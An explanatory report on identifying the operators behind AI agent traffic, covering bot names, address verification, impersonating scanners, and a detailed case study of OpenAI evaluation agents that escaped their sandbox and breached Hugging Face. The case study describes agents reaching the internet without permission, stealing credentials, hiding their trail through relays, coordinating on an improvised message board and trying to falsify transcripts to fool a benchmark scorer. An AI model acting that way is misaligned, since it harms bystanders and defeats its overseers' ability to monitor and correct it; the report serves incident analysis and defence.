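# Identifying which operator is behind autonomous agent traffic on the open internet

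## What does it mean to identify the operator of an agent?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, such as browsing a shop, posting a comment or running code, with little or no human direction at each step. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it running and answers for it. Attribution means linking an observed action to the operator responsible for it. This is often hard on the open internet, because a website can answer a request without proof of who sent it. *Moving past bots vs. humans* (Cloudflare, 2026) describes web clients as "unauthenticated by default". Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between many websites and their visitors, and it sells defences against bots (automated clients). Much of this field's vocabulary and many of its published figures come from Cloudflare, which has an interest in the problem looking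 large.

Identifying the operator was simpler with older bots. A search engine's crawler works for the company that runs it, so that company is the operator. *The age of agents*, a Cloudflare post by Lee from August 2025, contrasts OpenAI's crawler GPTBot, which fetches and indexes pages for OpenAI, with an agent whose user has told it to book a cheap flight to New York. The agent works for the person who wants the flight, though a company may own the browser it uses. Where a company runs agents on its own machines for many users (an agent service), the service and the user each fill part of the operator's role. Cloudflare's posts call only the service the "Operator", which can confuse people who also read the policy literature.

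### One purchase and the records it leaves

Suppose a woman asks her personal agent to find a kettle for under £40 and buy it. She is the user. Her agent service might be Meta's Muse or OpenAI's Dots. The service sends her request to an AI model hosted by a model vendor, which logs every call against a customer account. OpenAI is both the service and the vendor for Dots. A small agent company would more likely rent its model from a large AI lab.

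When the model's output calls for opening a shop's website, the agent opens it in a browser on a cloud provider's machine or in a remote browser rented from a specialist such as Browserbase. The traffic may also pass through a proxy, which forwards it under the proxy's own network address. The request usually reaches a content delivery network before it reaches the shop's own server. Companies that run these networks, such as Cloudflare, keep copies of a site's pages close to visitors and filter traffic on the site's behalf.

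| Party | What its records can hold | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| User | Her instruction and the result | Most of the steps in between |
| Agent service | Her account, her instruction, the agent's steps | What the shop did with the requests |
| Model vendor | Text sent to and from the model, and the paying account | The connection to the shop; the user's name, if the paying account is an agent company's |
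| Cloud, remote-browser or proxy provider | Which customer rented the machine or relay, and when | The instruction behind the visit |
| Content delivery network | The visitor's network address, how the connection opened, each request | Who stands behind the address |
| Shop | Pages requested, any login, any order | Everything that happened before the request arrived |

Tracing a visit from the shop's log back to the woman requires matching times and addresses across several companies. Each company owes its customers some confidentiality and may have deleted the relevant log. The search is shortest when one firm runs the service, the model and the browser, because that firm can trace the visit internally once the shop supplies the time and address. The firm must still be willing, or legally ordered, to disclose the result.

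A completed purchase is also the easy case, because the order includes a delivery address and a payment card. Most visits end before checkout. When an agent reads prices, tries a password or leaves a review, the shop has only the technical traces of the connection to identify its operator.

### What reaches the shop's server

Cloudflare sorts those traces into signals a client cannot avoid sending, optional signals it includes, and facts the server records on its own, such as the time of the request.

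A server needs a network address to send its reply to, so the address is hard to fake in an ordinary web visit, and some machine at that address did take part. The address does not establish who was using the machine. Several users, services or even companies can share one address, as Cloudflare noted when it set out the case for better methods, and addresses change as the infrastructure beneath them changes. Location is also a poor guide, because the address indicates where the machine is, and the operator may be on another continent. PPC Land (2026) reported an analysis by Decodo, a seller of proxy access, in which Virginia, which has an unusual concentration of data centres, accounted for 27% of all bot traffic from the United States.

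The user-agent string is a line in the request where the client names itself, and it can contain any text. Many agents name Google's Chrome browser there, partly because the web has had no clear way for a semi-automated browser to describe itself.

The start of the encrypted connection is more informative. Before any page is sent, the client and server must agree on how to encrypt it, so the client first sends a list of the methods it supports. Different programs send different lists, so the mismatch exposes a client that names itself Chrome but opens the connection as a simple script would. Such a pattern is called a fingerprint, and it identifies the software regardless of the name the client gives, but not who owns that copy. If a site uses a content delivery network, the network handles this exchange, and the shop's own server has only the information about it that the network passes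 on.

The last piece of evidence is the login, if there is one. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* points out that many sites already know the person behind a request from a login, from behaviour in the app or from past purchases. A login is strong evidence of which account is being used, but weak evidence of who or what is using it. If the woman gives her agent her password, the shop's log will look much the same whether she placed the order herself, her agent misread her instruction, or a thief's agent got hold of the password.

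Intermediaries weaken all of this evidence to varying degrees. A proxy receives the agent's traffic and forwards it to the shop over a separate connection, so the shop sees the proxy's address instead of the agent's. An ordinary proxy leaves the encrypted opening intact, so the shop may still recognise the software. A cloud browser removes even that clue because the browser itself runs in the data centre. The address, user-agent string and encrypted opening all belong to the rented machine and may look the same for thousands of unrelated customers. Even if the shop traces the machine to the company that rents it out, that company's customer may be another agent company with thousands of users of its own.

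Proxies have long had ordinary uses, such as routing employees' traffic and helping private individuals avoid tracking. A site that distrusted them could refuse the traffic and ask visitors to switch the service off. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), a position paper by Bryan Becker, is based on the claim that this remedy is becoming unworkable. Rijo (2026) gives the reasoning in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. Once most visitors arrive through an intermediary, a site can no longer turn intermediaries away, so it has to decide whether to trust them without any direct information about the user. Cloudflare's paper gives no figure for present agent traffic and no date for the change, so this is a forecast. But a site loses direct information about the user as soon as it admits its first cloud browser, whether or not the forecast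 is right.

### Hosted, local and self-hosted agents

How much of a trail exists depends heavily on where the agent and its model run.

Muse and Dots are hosted agents, so their requests reach a site from the service's machines. The site can't tell from those machines who the user is, but the service can identify its users at least as account holders. Some services also sign their requests cryptographically, which lets a site confirm which platform sent them.

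A local agent runs on the user's own computer. OpenClaw is one example, and Goose, an open-source tool from the payments company Block, began as another. A local agent's requests normally leave through the user's home or office connection, sometimes from the user's own browser with their logins already in place. No agent service sits between the user and the site, so the user alone is the operator. The site receives an address that leads fairly directly to a household or office, but it has more trouble telling that an agent is there because the person would have sent much of the same traffic anyway. If the agent calls a commercial model over the internet, the model vendor also has a log of those calls.

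When the operator runs the model as well as the agent, no vendor has an account to look up or a record of the instructions. Anyone with suitable hardware can do this by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters. The only remaining information is what the cloud host knows about the customer who rented the machine, or what an internet provider knows about the connection. If the operator also uses a proxy, the site has only the proxy's address and perhaps a fingerprint.

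### Four questions that look like one

People who ask who a visitor is may want to know whether it is automated, which software it is, which company runs it, or who is answerable for what it just did. In the kettle example, the answers might be that the visitor is automated, that it is a version of Chrome controlled by a program, and that the agent service runs it. The woman might be answerable, or perhaps the service if its software misread her instruction. Evidence that answers one of these questions often doesn't answer the next.

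Companies' large-scale counts of automated traffic differ. Osmonbekov's *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (2026) reports that, by Cloudflare's count, bots made 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which also uses Cloudflare's data, puts the share at 35.49% for July to September, but it counts all web requests, including those for the images and scripts that make up a page. A person's browser fetches dozens of these files per page, while many bots take only the text, which probably explains most of the gap. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, written for Cloudflare by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, says that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. These counts don't support so broad a claim, because they cover only Cloudflare's network, which serves a little over a fifth of the web, and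 bots are a majority only in the count of page requests.

Both percentages include search crawlers, scrapers and other scripts, so neither is the share of traffic that comes from agents. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that agents are the fastest-growing part of automated traffic, and HUMAN Security, another seller of bot defences, reported that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew 7,851% in a year. Growth that large mostly reflects a tiny starting point. Detection systems also count only the traffic that declares itself or matches a known signature, as Osmonbekov notes, so an agent that passes for a person is counted as human.

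A site that establishes that a visitor is automated has still learned little about whether to let it in. Cloudflare argues that there are "wanted bots" and "unwanted humans", and that a site should care about behaviour, such as whether the traffic is an attack, whether the load is reasonable, and whether anyone is gaming the advertisements. This seems right for deciding whether to serve a request, and it spares ordinary visitors from having to prove who they are. It helps much less after something has gone wrong, because a shop with a fraudulent order or a person defamed by an agent already knows what the behaviour was and needs somebody to hold to account.

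A fingerprint that identifies an automation tool does not identify the operator using it, because thousands of operators can use the same tool. Proof that a request came from a particular company's machines is more useful because it gives the victim someone to contact. Whether that company is responsible for the action depends on facts the site does not have, mainly what the user asked for and what the agent did with the instruction.

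### Why the law needs a person

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls the task of tying every action by an AI to some human principal "thin" identification. Its example is a story set in 2030. A man lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant starts copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small open-source agents, one of which brings in an outside network-mapping service. Three months later, two FBI agents visit him because his network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. The logs show an agent that gave its name as a particular build of Claude, Anthropic's model. Nobody claims that agent, and the small agents no longer exist.

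The name in the log is nearly useless here. The three argue that it would be naive to suppose Anthropic had ordered the intrusion and that a user's malice or mistake is likelier, but the name does not identify the user. The same problem arises if everyone was merely careless, because a court must know which agent acted and which person sent it before it can ask whether that person took reasonable care. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, lacked this information in July 2026, when it could not tell who was attacking it.

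Their closest comparison is with banking, where "Know Your Customer" rules require banks to tie transactions to identifiable people so that investigators can trace laundered money. Licensing would need the same link, because a regulator that licensed agents for medicine or finance could punish an unlicensed one only by finding its maker. They do not think identifying the operator is enough. The operator may be abroad, dead or unable to pay, and even a careful one cannot foresee everything an agent will do, so they also want the law to be able to penalize agents directly. That proposal is far more contestable, and the case for finding the human does not depend on it.

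The story is invented, and a real investigation might recover more information, for instance from the outside service's billing records. The argument about incentives is harder to dismiss. Everyone who makes or uses an agent knows they run some risk of liability, so other things being equal, they will prefer that its actions be hard to trace. Starting another copy of a model is also much easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a shell company.

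Cloudflare observes that some large crawlers and platforms identify themselves because they value reliable access to websites more than being untraceable. Others stay anonymous because they expect sites to block them, or because they act for users who have a fair claim to privacy. A system that relies on operators identifying themselves will therefore identify those that benefit from being recognised, and is unlikely to identify those intent on fraud or intrusion.

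## Why could Hugging Face not tell who was attacking it in July 2026?

The intrusion into Hugging Face is the best-documented case in which the victim of an agent attack could not name the operator. The operator was OpenAI, which was measuring how well its models could hack and did not know that they had reached the internet. Attribution should have been easy, because OpenAI ran the agents, the models and the machines itself and kept records of what the agents did, and no evidence has emerged that anyone there was trying to hide. Even so, the two companies did not realise they were investigating the same incident until a week after the last recorded action.

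According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, its agents were working through ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks a model to find and exploit flaws in software. The agents ran in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to test the models' full abilities. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They got onto the internet through an internal server that supplied software packages and searched other companies' systems for material about the benchmark.

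### The two sides, day by day

| July 2026 (UTC) | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | The earliest action it could later reconstruct dates from 02:28 on the 9th | Agents reach the internet, take over a container belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and find 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset |
| 11–12 | The intruder obtains internal credentials, then control of production machines | The evaluation continues |
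| 13 | Last reconstructed action, at 14:14 | Agents also take over OpenAI's own package server |
| 16 | Discloses an intrusion by an autonomous agent system, model unknown | Learns of the breach from the disclosure |
| 17 | Receives OpenAI's enquiry | Asks, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 | | A monitoring tool raises an alert at 12:03, and responders begin stopping the evaluation at 17:37 |
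| 20 | Recognises credentials that OpenAI has found | Connects the two cases |
| 21 | | Discloses that its models were responsible |

The date of OpenAI's first enquiry is uncertain. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, dates it to 16 July. Whichever date is right, OpenAI was asking whether it was a victim.

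Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described many thousands of actions by a "swarm of short-lived sandboxes" and said the software directing the agents seemed to derive from a tool for security research. This description fitted OpenAI's evaluation, but it would also have fitted a criminal group or an academic laboratory using similar software. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed the attack only to an autonomous agent system.

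### What Hugging Face had

Hugging Face already had a log of more than 17,000 events when it wrote on 16 July that it did not know which model had attacked it. That was nearly the whole record. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, the technical timeline it published on 27 July, put the total at about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's explanation of where the record of the attack came from. While expelling the intruder, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the Modal customer's container, which the agents had been using as a base. It then matched the commands in them against the logs of its own machines, which would otherwise have been most of what it had.

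The record was large because the agents tried many things. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, gives daily counts that put 7,677 of the actions on 11 July alone, the day the agents broke into the production machines. Most of the actions failed, and Hugging Face explained that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful path, in a passage skybrian reproduces in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The company could use the large record to work out what had happened, which credentials it had to replace and how far the intruder had got. But the log recorded commands that kept coming from the same borrowed machine, so more entries did not help identify who was behind them. The instruction that started the work and the name of the company that gave it were in OpenAI's records.

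The agents had also encrypted most of what they sent, and Hugging Face needed AI models to decode it. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the company first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because it resembled an attack. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own machines. breached.company, a site that covers security incidents, says that the first automated scan for stolen secrets found only about a quarter of those found after decoding. A clue to the operator in the same material could also have gone unnoticed for days.

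On 16 July, Hugging Face considered two explanations, both wrong: someone had bypassed a commercial model's safety rules, or someone was running an open-weight model that had none. Most of the attack was the work of an unreleased research model that OpenAI was running itself, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month. Nobody outside OpenAI had used the research model, so investigators would have had no sample of its behaviour to compare with the attacker's.

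Even the number of attackers was unclear from outside. Hugging Face's timeline refers throughout to "the agent", but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's package server, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the research organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, but the transcripts suggested to Wijk and colleagues that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked.

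### Why the trails led to other people

Investigators can normally use a network address, a login or a storage account to find someone to ask about an attack, but in this case each one led to a bystander.

The agents worked from the container on Modal. It belonged to a customer who had put a related security benchmark online without requiring a login. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the page let anyone on the internet run code there (quoted in Willison, 2026). An investigator could therefore trace the address to Modal and then to its customer, but the customer had no list of account holders to identify the visitor.

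The logins did not identify the attacker either. The agents entered Hugging Face with password-like tokens that its users had left exposed, so the first accounts in its logs belonged to people who were not involved in the attack. The agents also used a leaked credential to store files in an account at a company that OpenAI calls "Organization 1".

Between these places the agents used public web services as relays: temporary tunnels, sites for pasting text, and a service that records incoming web requests. breached.company counts more than 100 single-use addresses on that last service. The machines the agents controlled inside Hugging Face collected instructions from a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site, so there was no direct connection to the intruder to trace. The agents' own machines were also short-lived, so an investigator who identified one had little chance of finding it still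 running. Each new machine started from nothing and rebuilt its tools.

Errors continued after the operator was known. On 29 July, Forlini reports, Hugging Face corrected its technical timeline to make clear that the agents had misused a customer's code and had not compromised Modal's infrastructure. The distinction mattered a great deal to Modal, because reports of an attack that passed through five companies can damage the reputation of each. Mistaken attribution can also have international consequences. Schneier, a security technologist, thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Until 20 July, nobody outside OpenAI could have ruled out that it had.

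### How OpenAI made the link

The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own research systems, not Hugging Face. Agents running on a different unreleased model had begun breaking into those systems, and a monitoring tool noticed unusual account activity on the package server. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and began stopping the evaluation.

They then looked at earlier runs. One had involved a file stored publicly at Organization 1, and they used that file to identify the single account there that the agents had been using for storage. OpenAI preserved the account's contents. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in those contents and contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced.

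Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion into its own systems. It also said that during its investigation it had found the hostname of OpenAI's package server (the name other computers use to reach it) and the same account at Organization 1.

None of these three matches would have settled the question alone. A shared credential is nearly conclusive evidence if it came from inside Hugging Face during the attack, but much weaker evidence if it was one of the user credentials in a public dataset, where several people might have found it. OpenAI does not specify which kind the two were, and wrote only that the match made a single incident "possible". The storage account match was weak for the same reason, since the account's password was public too. The hostname pointed to OpenAI, but it was equally consistent with an attacker who had also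 broken into OpenAI. OpenAI had suspected something similar when it wrote as a worried customer.

Together, the matches are hard to explain as a coincidence, and they established that the two companies were looking at the same activity. OpenAI still needed its own records to establish which company the activity had come from. Those records showed its evaluation agents collecting the credentials.

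Hugging Face therefore had a clue that named OpenAI by 20 July at the latest. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first found the hostname, or whether anyone there understood what it was. If it was already in the evidence on 16 July, asking OpenAI directly might have saved four days. But the hostname may equally have been one unfamiliar string among thousands, still encoded or apparently the name of another victim.

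This account of the link comes from OpenAI. CrowdStrike, a security company working for OpenAI's outside lawyers, helped check the report's main findings. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how OpenAI investigated the incident because that was outside their agreed scope.

### What OpenAI already knew

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 26 May agents used leaked credentials to create a repository and a relay on Hugging Face's site, though OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this with the July attack. On 27 June a security alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using the package server to communicate and reach other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

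The agents' activity brought the package server down on 4 July. The next day responders found an unauthorised account with lasting access and other signs of a full takeover. They rebuilt the server, which also erased the message board, and the cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling the incident did not know how significant the message board was.

OpenAI therefore had good reason to suspect its own agents when it read Hugging Face's disclosure, but the facts were spread across several teams. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It estimates that its current monitoring, in which software reads the agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the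 estimate after it knew what to look for.

The delay in identifying the operator had consequences beyond Hugging Face. On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had got into four accounts on four public services. It did not name the services but promised to notify their owners directly, which suggests that at least some owners had not traced the activity themselves.

### Would better identification have closed the gap?

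Signed requests would probably have done little to identify the attacker. A company gives signing keys to agents it intends to send onto the web. OpenAI intended to keep these agents off the web, so their requests would have arrived unsigned.

If OpenAI had instead automatically signed every request leaving its package server, its name would have been in the logs three days before the break-in, because agents used that server on 8 July to try to fetch benchmark material from Hugging Face. Such fetches look innocent, but the signatures would have given investigators a lead when they later traced the attack. The intrusion itself came through the Modal container and the public relays, and a relay sends a new request without the original signature. By 13 July the agents also controlled the package server, so they might have been able to use a signing key stored there.

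An agent identifier, a label that identifies an agent and may lead to its operator, has a similar problem. The agents did name themselves. The one that started the main message board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its ExploitGym task. According to breached.company, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, 19 of them published cryptographic keys and signed 429 messages. The names helped the agents recognise one another, but an outsider could have learned from them at most which benchmark task an agent was working on.

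If OpenAI had labeled every sandbox with a contact address, the label would have been more useful than a bare hostname. It would have had to survive in the files the agents left behind, as the hostname evidently did, because a label carried only in a request disappears at the first relay. The agents would also have had to be unable to alter it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had tried to find ways to falsify their own transcripts to fool the scorer, and that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small successful falsifications. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters because those logs finally settled who was responsible.

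An enquiry channel to model vendors is the measure most likely to have shortened the gap. Hugging Face and OpenAI were already in contact by 17 July. Hugging Face knew which credentials the intruder had taken, and OpenAI's agents had been posting credentials to one another on its package server. If Hugging Face had sent OpenAI a list of the stolen credentials, scrambled to allow matching without revealing them, a search of the right logs would probably have found a match that day. That would have saved three days, or up to a week if the request had gone out on 13 July. A marker planted in the benchmark files could have served as another search term.

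A search for the attacker's commands would have had to cover OpenAI's internal research, because the agents belonged to no customer. A vendor that receives an abuse report would naturally search its customers' accounts. The search would also have produced some false matches. Hugging Face had sent many of the commands to Anthropic's models for analysis, so a search at Anthropic would have found Hugging Face itself. A vendor could quickly rule out such matches by checking when each request arrived and who sent it.

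Hugging Face did not know which vendor to ask, so it would have had to ask all the large ones. It had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July, but OpenAI's account of the link does not mention any help from law enforcement. If the operator had been running a downloaded model, there would have been no second company with matching credentials to call on 20 July.

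## How do agents name themselves, and can the name be trusted?

Hugging Face did not know whom to ask about the attack because it had no name to go on. Many companies want websites to recognise their software, and they use a convention much older than AI agents. A company picks a name for its bot, puts it in the user-agent string of every request, and explains on a public page what the bot does. Anyone can send the same text, so a site must check the name against something harder to copy, usually the network address, before relying on it.

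### Names for crawlers, fetchers and agents

The large AI companies run several bots and name each one separately, so that a site can appear in a company's search results and still keep its pages out of the training data. OpenAI and Anthropic document the names of their own bots, and Cloudflare's *Bot reference* lists the bot names of twelve companies.

| Company | Collects training data | Builds a search index | Fetches a page for a user |
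|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Google | No separate crawler name; sites opt out with the word Google-Extended | Googlebot | A group of "user-triggered fetchers" |
| Perplexity | None listed | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User |

Separate names help a site only if the company keeps the purposes separate. Google also uses what Googlebot collects for its AI-generated answers, so a site that blocks Googlebot to refuse that use also drops out of Google's search results, which few sites can do without. Cloudflare found that, over two months, Googlebot reached almost twice as many individual pages as ClaudeBot or GPTBot.

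The bots in the last column are the closest to agents, but they mostly retrieve a page so that a model can answer a question. An agent that clicks, types and buys needs a full browser, which sends an ordinary browser's user-agent string unless the company changes it. Anthropic changed it for Duet, its personal agent. Loosemore (2026) reports in *Duet is a polite agent* that he asked a preview version about bin collections and found that its browser adds "claude-agent" to the string. He called for Meta's Muse and another agent, Instinct, to do the same.

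These names identify a product but reveal nothing about its user. In November 2026, however, a fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, exposed some users' e-mail addresses to websites. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Claude Code schickte Mailadressen an Websites* that Anthropic had given the model each user's account e-mail address so that it would stop inventing authors' names in code comments. Some websites ask automated visitors for a contact address, and when the model wrote its own web requests, it sometimes put the user's address in the user-agent string. The user who reported the fault said he was now receiving dozens of scam e-mails a day. Anthropic confirmed the bug and added a safeguard.

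A site trying to trace those requests would have had the operator's e-mail address immediately. But every other site the agent visited in this way also received the address, including sites with no complaint against it, and the users had not agreed to that. Sites also could not have relied on the address, since a malicious client can just as easily insert someone else's.

### What robots.txt can and cannot do

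robots.txt is a text file in which a site's owner lists the parts of the site that bots should avoid, either for all bots or for particular names. The convention dates from 1994. The file only makes a request, and the server will still hand a page to a bot that ignores it unless the owner has set up a separate block.

Anthropic promises to honour robots.txt for all three of its bots. It advises site owners against blocking its IP addresses, because a blocked crawler can't read the file. OpenAI follows robots.txt for GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, but warns that the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a person has asked for the page. On 9 December 2025, OpenAI removed the wording that had put ChatGPT-User under the same rules, according to *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*.

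OpenAI's reasoning is somewhat persuasive, since people don't consult robots.txt before opening a page in a browser. But publishers wrote these rules partly to keep companies from using their pages to answer readers' questions elsewhere, and a company can do that with a page it fetches for a user.

Known Agents, a company that helps sites manage their robots.txt files, reports in *The Agentic Web Index* that bots follow the rules in those files 98.5% of the time across more than 5,000 websites. That is plausible for bots that give their names, but we probably can't infer much from it about bots that pose as people.

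### Checking a request that calls itself ChatGPT-User

A request in the kettle shop's log might have a user-agent string containing "ChatGPT-User/1.0" and a link to OpenAI's page about its bots. OpenAI publishes both details, so anyone can copy them, and their presence doesn't prove that OpenAI sent the request.

The shop first needs the visitor's network address. If it uses a content delivery network, connections to its server come from that network's machines, and the visitor's address arrives in a line that the network adds to the request. A visitor who reaches the shop's server directly can forge that line, so the shop should trust it only on connections from its content delivery network.

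The shop then downloads OpenAI's current list of address ranges for ChatGPT-User and checks that the visitor's address falls inside one of them. OpenAI keeps a different list for each bot, so the GPTBot list won't do. An address that is close to a listed range but outside it should fail the check. HUMAN Security's *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025) reports more than 14,000 requests under the ChatGPT-User name from 40.84.221.0, which was outside two nearby ranges on OpenAI's list that together covered 40.84.221.208 to 40.84.221.239.

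| Where the address falls | What the shop can conclude |
|---|---|
| Inside the ChatGPT-User list | The request came from a machine OpenAI uses for these fetches. A ChatGPT user probably prompted it, and OpenAI may have a record of which one |
| Inside the list for another OpenAI bot | OpenAI's machines probably sent it, but the name is wrong for that address. The shop should refresh its lists and ask OpenAI |
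| Outside the lists, in the Microsoft cloud that OpenAI rents | The name is probably false, because any Microsoft customer can send requests from there. A new OpenAI address missing from an old copy of the list would look the same |
| Anywhere else | The name is almost certainly false, and the sender is unknown |

Even a successful check identifies only OpenAI, which would have to search its own records to find the user. A failed check is even less useful for identifying the operator, because it rules out only one company. Address ranges are also reassigned over time, so a shop that may need to investigate later should keep a dated copy of the list with its logs.

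HUMAN Security ran this kind of check on its customers' traffic for two weeks in July 2025, covering 16 AI crawlers and fetchers. About 5.7% of requests under their names failed. ChatGPT-User was by far the worst, with about 10.1 million verified requests a day and 2 million false ones, or one in six. Nearly all of the false ones came from the same Microsoft network as the real ones, so a site that checked only the network would have accepted them.

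HUMAN Security's method counts any request from outside the published list as false. Some of these could have been genuine requests from OpenAI machines missing from the list. But the number of requests counted as false stayed almost constant from day to day, while the number of verified requests rose and fell with ChatGPT's use, which suggests that the two groups came from separate sources.

Google offers another check, called reverse DNS. The domain name system (DNS), which turns the names of websites into network addresses, can also hold a name for an address. A site looks up the name recorded for the visitor's address and checks that it belongs to one of Google's domains. It then looks up that name and checks that it leads back to the same address. The second lookup is needed because whoever controls an address can record any name for it, including one in Google's domains, but only Google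 can make a name in its own domains lead to that address. With this check, the site doesn't have to keep a list up to date, but it works only if the bot's company has set up such names for its machines.

Both methods depend on the company publishing something to check against. Castle, which sells fraud detection, found in 2025 that Anthropic published no fixed addresses for ClaudeBot, and early in 2026 PPC Land's *Anthropic clarifies what its three web crawlers do* still reported that sites had no reliable way to verify it. Anthropic now publishes a list. A company's list can also cover fewer addresses than a site expects. PPC Land found 21 address ranges in the GPTBot list in August 2026, none of them in the newer IPv6 format, so a request from an IPv6 address using GPTBot's name would have failed the check.

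### Bots that borrow an AI company's name

Using an AI company's name helps an attacker if a site waives its usual defences for that name. Sites do this because they want to appear in AI search results or fear turning away customers. HUMAN Security suspects that attackers often impersonate fetchers such as ChatGPT-User for this reason, and because real users' requests come at irregular times, which makes extra traffic harder to notice.

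The most transparent measurement comes from GreyNoise, a security company that monitors automated scanning of the internet. Its *Threat Actors Posing as AI Crawlers* describes scanners that looked for files containing passwords and cloud access keys. Between 28 July and 23 August 2026, requests under six names belonging to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity came from the same 824 addresses in nearly equal volume. GreyNoise found none of these addresses on the companies' published lists. The false ClaudeBot string matched the real one character for character.

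Other evidence supported this conclusion. All six names shared one fingerprint, which over 90 days had also appeared with more than 1,500 other user-agent strings, mostly those of ordinary browsers. The scanners never requested robots.txt under the six names, whereas Anthropic's real crawler requested it more than any other file. Another 263,849 sessions used the name Google-Extended, which no Google crawler sends because it exists only for site owners to use in robots.txt. The name alone therefore showed that these sessions were false, without a check of their IP addresses.

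GreyNoise could therefore show that the names were false, but it did not identify the operator. The 824 addresses were spread over 795 small networks, so there was no single provider to ask. GreyNoise saw only the requests, so it can't tell whether any site returned a file.

Other companies report similar activity. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* counts more than 6 million requests that posed as AI crawlers while searching for credentials and other private files. Fastly runs a content delivery network and sells filtering rules against such impostors. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes a single actor that used the names of 32 AI bots. *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that these included OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers. The three companies may have seen some of the same scanners, so their counts should not be added together.

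Most of these names belong to crawlers, but attackers have begun to use agents' names as well. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, reports a case from Cequence, which sells bot defences. Over one week in October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and ended in an error. Cequence concluded that attackers were trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk, known as credential stuffing.

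The total was about one and a half times all the genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week. This compares one heavily attacked site with the traffic Cequence could see, so it is a poor guide to how common false names are. The sign-in failures are strong evidence of abuse but weaker evidence that the name was false, since a real agent with a malicious user could behave the same way. Pogorelec doesn't mention an address check, which could have shown whether the name was false.

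Fingerprint, which sells tools for recognising devices, surveyed 300 leaders in American financial services, and 79% said they had detected malicious bots posing as AI assistants or search crawlers (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors*). While 95% were confident that they could tell the difference, only 45% said they had caught and stopped impostors in real time. These figures reflect executives' impressions of their own defences and leave out any impostors their companies didn't notice.

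### Agents that look like ordinary browsers

Cequence's report also describes the reverse case, a real agent that did not identify itself as one. In September 2026, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, new automated traffic appeared on a major telecom carrier's sites. Within three weeks, it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent signed in, passed the carrier's extra security checks, read bills and put phones in shopping baskets, but its user-agent strings named an ordinary desktop browser.

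A browser update exposed the agents. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to move to a new version, but the share of this traffic using it rose from almost none to about 98% in 48 hours, as would happen if one company updated all its machines at once. The carrier let the traffic continue and monitored it. Because the visitors had signed in, the carrier knew whose accounts they were using, but not which service was acting on those accounts. The launch date is only circumstantial evidence of which service it was.

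*AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives a broader figure from Arkose Labs, another seller of bot defences. In the third quarter of 2026, 97.7% of the agent sessions that Arkose considered legitimate included no verified disclosure of identity. Some of those agents may well have given a name that Arkose could not check, so the figure does not mean that nearly all of them were hiding their identity.

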